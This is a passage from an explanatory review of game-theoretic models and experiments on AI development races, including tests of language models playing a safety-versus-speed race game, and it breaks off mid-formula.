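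Better science might reduce the uncertainty about the threshold before it is too late. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether this would help, using nearly the same game in dollars with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. The threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Before the sixth of ten rounds, some groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Cooperation still failed in the groups given the wider range. The narrower range increased payments and lowered the chance of disaster, though not reliably.

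A rough calculation may explain this. Near the top of the range, paying one more dollar lowers the chance of disaster by 1/w, where w is the width of the range in dollars. A disaster would cost each player 90% of the roughly $18 it has left, so paying that dollar is worthwhile only if the range is no wider than about $17. The narrower warning left a range of $24, so it made restraint more attractive but did not make full safety each player's best choice.

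### A race with a prize

Players who held back in the climate games saved money but gained no lead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had players compete for a lead. They paired people online as rival companies, and 340 completed the experiment. In each round, both players chose between a safe move, worth one step of progress, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

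Players also earned a few points each round, always more for an unsafe move. At the end, the winner might suffer a setback and lose all its points. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who finished behind faced no such risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate what players can expect if each sticks to one move throughout. The last column gives the share of people's moves that were unsafe from the second round on.

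| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | People's unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At 60% and 90%, this looks like Barrett's coordination game, because each player does best by matching the moves they expect from the rival. But in a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, a player who makes one unsafe move and then eight safe ones finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always plays safe, and wins. This carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the expected score from 59 points to about 99. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Among the four simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compare, restraint survives only at 90%, and only in players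 who start safe and then copy the rival's last move.

At its main settings, their model of how such strategies spread predicts almost entirely unsafe play at 10% and 60% and almost entirely safe play at 90%. People's play differed far less between levels. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the hypothesis that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. People did take more risk at the 10% level, which the researchers added later. But 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two, and the difference in risk-taking was no longer statistically clear after adjusting for nationality and other traits. People's taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict unsafe moves either.

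The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's next move. Among players whose own last move was safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made one, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. This may overstate how much people copied each other, because in some pairs both players may have been inclined to take risks anyway. In a second analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, just short of statistical significance.

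The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, those who were ahead took fewer risks, but the difference was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. After making an unsafe move themselves, players who were ahead took slightly more risks. Both findings are also exploratory, since Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their registered hypotheses had failed.

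### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models. Each model played ten races against itself at each risk level. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5 nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4 nano came closest to people, at 54%.

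They also responded differently to risk. The table gives the share of unsafe moves over whole races for the five models with published figures at each level.

| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

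The three Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, whereas people barely did between 60% and 90%. The two GPT models showed no steady response. Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, making unsafe moves almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

To compare responses to a rival, Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model on each population's moves and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5 nano, for which the gap between the players mattered most. The 43% for Claude Opus 5 probably doesn't reflect imitation, because both copies of the model chose according to the risk level, which made each one's last move a good predictor of the other's next.

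People's play was also more varied than the models'. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people. GPT-5 nano stayed within three patterns 95% of the time, and every Claude Opus 5 race that they examined fit one of two. Some of this difference arises because the human players were hundreds of different people paired with strangers, while each model played copies of itself. The experiment did not include races between models from different companies, which could go differently.

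Instructions to the models had a much larger effect than any measured in people. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive to the models on a six-step scale from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that delegated such decisions to a model could therefore change how much risk it takes through a single sentence in the instructions, even unintentionally.

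In races with three to five players, the number of players had no consistent effect on how often the models made unsafe moves. GPT-5 nano made them 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five players, while GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so the effect of an additional rival cannot be separated from the effect of the payoffs. GPT-5 nano made unsafe moves more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), but GPT-5.4 nano made them at nearly the same rate in every position.

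A model may also choose a move without keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters. These results are a reason to check the other models, but they don't show that larger ones make the same mistakes.

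### Putting the prize and the shared danger together

An AI race may combine a prize for being ahead with a disaster that everyone shares, and neither kind of experiment tests the two together. The climate games have a shared disaster but no prize for being ahead, and in the race game, which does have a prize, the setback affects only the winner. The payoffs still allow some rough predictions.

If each expensive chip in the climate game also reduced its buyer's lead by an amount worth v euros, the dividing line would become 15/(0.95 + v). At €0.60 per chip, the line would drop from 15.8 to 9.7, and even the 145-to-155 range, where groups did fairly well, would be too wide. A modest reward for being ahead could therefore undo the restraint that players show when they know the threshold almost exactly.

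A worse disaster has the opposite effect. If each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15, even the 100-to-200 range would be within the line, because one percentage point of risk would be worth €0.95 to each player. No group has tried this, and the students had only €31 each to lose. Multiplying every payoff by the same factor doesn't move the line. The small stakes therefore matter mainly because people may behave differently when the sums are large, and because a real catastrophe may be much larger relative to the cost of avoiding it than €15 is to a €1 chip.

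Applying the setback to both players in the race game would not necessarily make them more careful. Currently, a safe player with an unsafe rival keeps its five points whatever happens to the winner. If one setback wiped out both players' points, the safe player's expected score would fall to about half a point at the 90% level, while matching the rival would still be worth about seven. The safe player would then have no reason to stay behind, and players would be as tempted as before to move ahead of a safe rival.

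One player's shortfall also matters less in the climate games, because they have a total threshold. When the threshold was known but the impact was not, groups bought between 152 and 161 chips, so a player could fall one or two chips short without doing harm. With a frontier threshold, extra restraint by nine players cannot make up for a tenth player who goes too far.

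## The 2013 model of teams racing to build AI first

Every player's restraint counted toward the total in the chip game, but in a race to build AI first, perhaps only the winner's restraint counts. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early formal model of such a race. Later work on AI races often starts from it.

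Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of how careful the losers were.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, at which a team would prefer the disaster. Two firms on good terms still have a high enmity if the winner will take nearly all the profits.

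Each team in this model knows how much risk comes with each level of safety, so no team has to guess where a danger threshold lies. A team's safety buffer is its safety level, s.

### When the teams know who is ahead

Suppose all capabilities are public, and let Δ be the leader's lead over the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety below s − Δ, because it has to make up the lead by taking fewer precautions. Winning this way is worth just under s − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success. The second team therefore stays behind as long as

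s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. A leader that takes more precautions than this loses the race, and one that takes fewer runs an extra risk for nothing. The leader's safety is therefore

s = Δ/e,

or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

| Lead | Leader's safety (enmity 0.5) | Chance of disaster (enmity 0.5) | Chance of disaster (enmity 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 50% |
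| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% | 95% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

When the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, if the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the second team could win with a safety of just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.3 to it, compared with 0.25 for staying behind. If the leader chose 0.4, the second team would have to go below 0.2 to win, and staying behind would be worth 0.2, so it would have no reason to try. In a dead heat, each team can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so the only stable level of safety is zero. This leaves no buffer, even though both teams know that disaster is then certain.

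The formula gives the safest of several equilibria. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the second team's own safety is 0.2. It's going to lose anyway, so choosing less would not in itself make it worse off, but the leader would then have to take fewer precautions to stay ahead. If the second team took none at all, the leader would have to reduce its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%. That outcome is less plausible, because the second team would regret its choice if it won by accident. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds some luck to the race. This version has only one equilibrium, which approaches the safest equilibrium of the 2013 model as the luck becomes negligible.

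### When they know less

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If µ is 1, this lets the weakest possible team match a fully careful team of the highest capability, but if µ is 4, it closes only a quarter of the gap. A high µ therefore means that capability counts for more than risk-taking.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the cut gains the team εse/µ. It costs ε/n, because the team carries the extra risk whenever it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at

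s = µ/(en).

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to this state. Organisations knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead to it.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', the same comparison leads to

s = x/(en − e + 1).

Weak teams now take the fewest precautions. They are unlikely to win, so they lose little by taking extra risk, and the higher score it brings could still put them ahead. To find the overall chance of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues average the winner's risk over all the capabilities the teams might have.

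| What the teams know | Winner's safety, at most 1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ is at least en |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ is below en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ is below e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

### What raises and lowers the risk

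Armstrong and colleagues plot the chance of disaster for two and five teams, at enmities of 1 and 0.5. Their formulas give these values at two points along the curves:

| µ | Enmity | Teams | Nobody's capability known | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
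| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

The risk falls as µ, the importance of capability in deciding the winner, rises, whatever the teams know. When µ is close to zero, the race depends almost entirely on who skips the most precautions, so no team takes any. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change µ, because it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research toward approaches where cutting corners gains a team little time.

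Lower enmity also reduces the risk, since a team that would be fairly content with a rival's success has less reason to skimp on safety. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. A promise to share the profits would work in the same way. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies such a promise using the public-information version of the model. Halving the enmity doubles the safety that a given lead allows, up to the maximum of 1. It has no effect when the leading teams are tied, because the leader's safety is then zero at any enmity above zero.

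More teams usually mean more risk. When capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. With n teams, this gap is µ/(n + 1) on average, so it shrinks from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five. A new team that is far behind the top two does not affect the risk. In the shared-pool game, extra users raised the risk for a different reason, because each had a smaller share to lose.

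When teams know only their own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against several others. With an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ exceeds about 3.8. At a µ of 5, the risk is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two, a small absolute difference. Armstrong and colleagues don't treat this as a good reason to split teams up, partly because the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other.

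### Why knowing more can be worse

Teams in this model are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. Once they learn their own, even the strongest possible team chooses no more safety than it would without that knowledge, and weaker teams generally choose less. Weak teams choose less safety because they have little to lose, and stronger teams have to take that into account when choosing their own safety level.

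Learning the rivals' capabilities as well has a mixed effect. Suppose µ is 4 and two teams have an enmity of 1. The risk is 8% if each team knows only its own capability and 23% if both know everything. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, so all the teams must be weak. The chance of this falls as 1/µⁿ as µ grows. With public information, the winner takes risks whenever the top two teams are close together, and the chance of that falls only as 1/µ. Two strong, closely matched teams are therefore fairly safe as long as neither knows how close the other is.

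When µ and enmity are both low, the effect reverses, and more information lowers the risk. At a µ of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, two fully informed teams face a 42% risk, compared with 56% if each knows only its own capability. Fully informed teams often discover that the leader is far enough ahead to take more care. Armstrong and colleagues suggest more sharing in such cases and more secrecy when µ or enmity is high, though they warn that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements.

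The case for secrecy also depends on the teams choosing only once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain when teams can watch each other and respond.

### When the better team can lose

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this for a race between two states. Each state's performance is its capability minus its safety, as before, and a state that is ahead by d wins with probability

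1/(1 + exp(−md)).

The parameter m measures the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a team a 52% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 73% chance if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

Luck makes a close race much less dangerous. From their payoffs, two states of equal capability that know they are level each choose a safety of

s = 2/(me),

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and an m of 10, each chooses 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60% instead of 100%. If m is 4 or less, both choose full safety. A slightly better score is no longer worth much because it no longer decides the race. The certain ruin of the 2013 dead heat thus depends on the assumption that a hair's breadth settles everything.

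The same change weakens the argument for secrecy. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6, and safer below that. States that know they are close had cut their safety to gain a tiny advantage, and they restore it quickly once that advantage adds less to their chance of winning. Weak states that don't know how strong their rival is adjust more slowly. Even at the extreme where the better performer always wins, the 2013 formulas put the risk at about 49% with either kind of information for these settings. Not knowing even one's own capability remains at least as safe as knowing it, whatever the value of m.

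Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of information with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that reliable information might have prevented the race, but by their own figures the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965.

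Their example of rising decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the US government could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb. It spent far more on the project and put less weight on safety. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity had risen along with decisiveness, and the example can't separate their effects.

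They also change who can cause the disaster. In the 2013 model only the winner can, which makes the danger similar to a frontier threshold. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests count too, with a weight of γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's. When states know nobody's capability, their safety is multiplied by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e),

unless they are already at the maximum. If both states' tests count equally and enmity is 1, each state takes only half as many precautions. Part of the benefit of its care now comes when its rival wins, and at an enmity of 1 it places no value on that. Spreading the responsibility for safety therefore makes bitter rivals less careful.

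In another version, states differ in how bad they consider a disaster. A state that greatly fears disaster chooses less safety against a rival that fears it less than against one that fears it equally. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies fear disaster more, by analogy with evidence that they take more care to avoid casualties in war. The mathematical result holds for any rival that fears disaster less, whether or not that assumption is right.

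### One choice, made once

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, with each cutting its safety a little in response to the others. In the mathematics, though, all the teams choose once, at the same time, so no team can slow down, show its rivals that it has, and see whether they slow down too.

This assumption matters a great deal. Take two teams with publicly known capabilities, an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.05. In equilibrium, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. The expected payoff is 0.1 for the leader and 0.05 for the follower. The table shows how the outcome would change if one team could visibly commit to full safety before the other chose.

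| | Winner | Chance of disaster | Leader expects | Follower expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | Leader | 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Follower binds itself first | Leader | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Leader binds itself first | Follower | 5% | 0.475 | 0.95 |

If the follower goes first, the leader can match its full safety and still win. If the leader goes first, the follower overtakes it with a safety of just under 0.95. The leader loses the race by being cautious, but the risk still falls from 90% to 5% because the follower fears disaster just as much and has only a small gap to close. A follower that cared less about disaster might be less careful.

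Both teams gain, whichever goes first. But a promise from the follower isn't enough, because if the leader believed it and chose full safety, the follower could secretly cut its own safety to just under 0.95 and win, which would be worth almost twice as much to it as second place. The arrangement also works only if enmity is below 1. At 1, the follower values the leader's success no more than a disaster, so it gains nothing from making the leader safer.

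The teams also cannot leave AI unbuilt. One of them always wins, and because the worst possible result is worth 0, winning is never worse than disaster. The model can be used to study how carefully teams race, but not whether they would be better off if nobody raced.

The model also assumes that safety work never helps a team compete. Each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, whether the team is strong or weak. In practice, the work that makes a system reliable can also make it more useful, and a firm can lose customers after a visible failure. If so, safety lowers a team's score by less than the model assumes, and a team can be safer with the same lead.

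*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also delay so they can learn from a rival's experience. The 2013 model does not include this kind of waiting, because its teams learn nothing from each other once the race has begun.

The rule that a larger lead is always safer also depends on the model's structure. In the 2013 model, a team that is far behind loses and can't do any damage. *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. In its model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up with the leader. But when enmity is high, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the results.

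### From teams to markets

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, keep the choice between speed and safety but add market structure. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of being first, while safety makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but slows development.

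Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that splitting the industry's fixed pool of resources among more firms is enough to raise the danger. A larger share of those resources goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Armstrong and colleagues also found more risk with more teams when capabilities were public, but in their model each new team brought its own randomly drawn capability.

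They also find that achieving AGI has a positive expected value for a firm when the number of firms is below a critical level, and a negative one above it. Firms go on racing even when the expected value is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

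In an example with invented numbers, AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it. Every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, while a safe AGI earns its builder 10 and the others nothing. The winner can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and a loser can expect −8. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave each of them with 0. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm does better by 6 if it builds AGI first. The 2013 model can't produce this result because it has no outcome in which nobody builds AI.

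Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk when AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris reports that in markets with few firms, more resources can improve safety because developers have enough to spend on both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a market with two or three developers, even though it would slow them down. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

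Unlike the 2013 teams, these firms can sometimes slow their rivals by convincing them that they will put more into safety and move more slowly themselves. The rivals' best response is then to slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. A cautious government project could have a similar effect on private firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such policies improve welfare only in some environments. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm which calls for regulation while investing heavily in AI isn't necessarily being inconsistent, because a rule that binds all the firms would reduce the pressure on it to keep up.

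## Moving early for fear of losing, and when fear of disaster wins

Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, real developers can hold a system back while they work out how to use it safely, at the risk that a rival deploys first. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model this choice in a race between two states for a decisive military or political advantage from a new technology. Knowledge has three levels, and in each period each state has a fixed chance of moving up one. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying below the third level risks a disaster for both states. At the third level, the technology is perfectly safe and certain to win.

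Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, where e is enmity. Enmity is assumed to be below 1, so no state considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both states are at the second level and plan to wait for the third. Each then has an even chance of winning, which is worth −e/2. If one deploys the weaker version instead, it ends the race with probability k, by winning or by causing a disaster, and δ is the chance of the disaster. If nothing happens, the state is back to an even chance. Deploying is therefore worth −δ − (1 − k)e/2, which beats waiting when

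ek > 2δ.

With an enmity of 0.3, k = 0.5 and a disaster risk of 5%, waiting is worth −0.15 and deploying is worth −0.125, so the plan to wait fails even though both states know that a risk-free version is coming.

Safety research can make disaster more likely in this model. In an example with the same numbers, one state starts a level ahead. If the most powerful version carries a risk below about 17%, both states use it at every stage. Between 17% and 20%, the trailing state waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and the states use only the weaker version if they tie at the second level. Research that cuts the risk from just over 20% to just under 17% therefore raises the overall chance of disaster. At higher enmity, states use the powerful version even when it is riskier, so the same research is more likely to help.

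In the model, a capable laggard can also be dangerous. In another example, a laggard's best technology carries an 11% risk, but if the laggard caught up, it could deploy something just as powerful at a 1% risk. Outsiders might make such a race safer by helping the laggard, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues think that reducing enmity may work better than either.

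### The region where rivals deploy at a loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, also lets waiting buy safety, but assumes that a country that holds back will see its rival deploy. After τ years of safety research, AGI works as intended with probability

π(τ) = 1 − exp(−λτ),

where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5, π is 39% after one year, 63% after two and 78% after three, so each year adds less than the one before. A party's safety buffer in this model is the research it completes before deploying.

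Let V be the value of a working AGI, I the cost of deploying it, D the cost of a disaster to each country and S the follower's share of the value. The leader and the follower can expect

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines. Leading is better than following once V exceeds the preemption threshold, where L = F:

V_P = I/[(1 − 2S)π].

D has dropped out. The leader expects a gain rather than a loss only above the survival threshold, where L = 0:

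V_S = [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π].

Both are values of AGI at which a country's calculation changes, not danger thresholds. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". Inside it, a country would rather deploy first than come second, even though it expects a loss from deploying.

The table starts with a disaster cost of 100, a deployment cost of 10, an 80% chance of safety and a payoff of zero for the follower, then changes one number at a time.

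| Change | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Width of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| Disaster costs 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 50 |
| Chance of safety is 60% | 16.7 | 83.3 | 66.7 |
| Deployment costs 20 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Follower gets 10% | 15.6 | 41.7 | 26 |
| Follower gets 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 | none |

A worse disaster and less safety research both widen the region. Sharing enough of the prize closes it, but sharing a little can widen it slightly, because the leader's smaller prize also raises the survival threshold.

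In Tan's model, the value of AGI fluctuates randomly, with a steady trend and constant volatility. In investment models, such fluctuations are usually a reason to wait. Here they don't affect the thresholds, as Tan acknowledges, because L and F compare payoffs at a single moment.

A planner acting for both countries would count the disaster twice and deploy only at a value of 62.5 in the base case. Tan proposes two ways to make the countries wait for that value. One is to give the follower a share of (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D], which is the 40% in the table. The other is to make the leader liable for 2D if its AGI proves unsafe. This liability raises the preemption threshold to 62.5, but it also raises the leader's survival threshold to 87.5. Countries would still deploy at an expected loss to themselves, though no longer at a combined loss once the penalty is counted as a transfer.

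No country could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and Tan recommends the liability mainly for disasters that people would survive. But the deposit may not need to be that large. In Tan's formula, the deployer pays the penalty only if the AGI fails. Under the proposed rule, anyone who deployed without a safety certificate would lose the deposit whether or not the AGI failed. In the base case, a certain loss of 40 deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 200.

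The pressure to go first is stronger if a country believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Two rivals can both believe this, though at least one must be wrong. The belief adds D(π_self − π_rival) to a country's gain from going first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If a country gives itself an 80% chance of safety and its rival 60%, the premium is 20 in the base case, twice the cost of deploying. The country would then deploy even a worthless AGI to keep its rival from going first. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

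### When the size of the disaster cancels out

D cancels because Tan compares leading with following. In both cases someone deploys at the same moment and with the same chance of safety, so the country's choice doesn't affect the risk. If neither country deploys, each gets 0. The next table adds this outcome to the base case and gives each country an even chance of being first if both deploy at once.

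| Value of AGI | Neither deploys | Deploying first | Coming second | Both deploy at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (inside the region) | 0 | −10 | −20 | −15 |
| 45 (above the region) | 0 | 6 | −20 | −7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma at a value of 45 but a coordination game at 25, where each country does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. If the loss from a disaster rises from 100 to 150, deploying first at a value of 45 yields −4 instead of 6, and the game becomes a coordination game there too. A worse disaster therefore enlarges the range in which two countries that trust each other can hold back, even though in Tan's account it also enlarges the region of reckless deployment.

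It also strengthens that restraint. If the harm from a disaster is set at 25, a country should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to deploy. If the harm is set at 200, that threshold rises to 86%.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result with fewer parts. Each of two countries chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets A, the second gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. Let x be the chance that a country at the baseline pace still beats an accelerating rival. Against a rival at the baseline pace, accelerating gains a country

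(0.5 − x)(A − B)

and costs it c. If the prize gap is 10 and x is 20%, the gain is 3, so both countries can hold to the baseline if c is above 3. Against a rival that is already accelerating, the country pays c whatever it does, and only there does the shared cost cancel. Restraint is also easier in a repeated version if careful development earns good returns before AGI arrives.

Tan replies that this describes the situation before a race begins, and that once it is under way, the default expectation is that a rival will accelerate. The payoffs cannot settle this claim because it is about expectations. A stronger argument for Tan's side is that the countries face the choice repeatedly while safety improves.

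If the value stays at 25 and research continues, deploying first becomes profitable even against a patient rival once π reaches 88%. Both countries can foresee a rush at that point. Each would do better by going slightly before it, and its rival knows this, so each has a reason to go earlier still. This reasoning repeats until it reaches the first moment when leading is no worse than following, which is when π is 40% and each country expects to lose 60. Tan notes that competition in earlier preemption models drives entry to the same kind of point. If both countries could wait until safety was almost certain and split the gain, each would get about 7.5.

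That chain of reasoning depends on countries thinking many steps ahead and being able to deploy without warning. Inspection could interrupt it for a while. If monitors confirm that the follower is a year away from being able to deploy, Tan expects the leader to ignore the preemption threshold and wait for the survival threshold, so the catch-up time works as a safety buffer. Tan expects this buffer to fail near the end, when a follower that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining inspection with prize-sharing.

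### Racing or pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put the possibility of mutual restraint at the centre. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose once between racing to superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant work, and a moratorium. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1/[1 + exp(−Δ/σ)],

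where Δ is its lead in capability and σ sets how much luck matters. (The decisiveness m of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model is 1/σ.) A side that races against a pausing rival adds 0.15 to its relative capability, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster. With a lead and a σ of 0.1 each, the frontrunner wins 73% of the time when both pause and 38% when only the laggard races.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a disaster −C. W is the winner's advantage, and a W of 1 means the winner takes everything. The expected payoffs for W = 1 and C = 3, with the same lead and σ, are below, with the frontrunner's first in each pair.

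| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.10, 0.25 |
| Frontrunner races | 0.37, −0.34 | 0.17, −0.22 |

Each side does best by matching the other, so there are two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard does only slightly better by pausing too (0.27) than by racing (0.25).

Roussel and colleagues give general formulas for the cost of disaster at which a player switches to pausing. Let q be the player's own chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, and let B be 0.15/σ. A player pauses against a pausing rival if

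C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − exp(−B))q − 1,

and against a racing rival if

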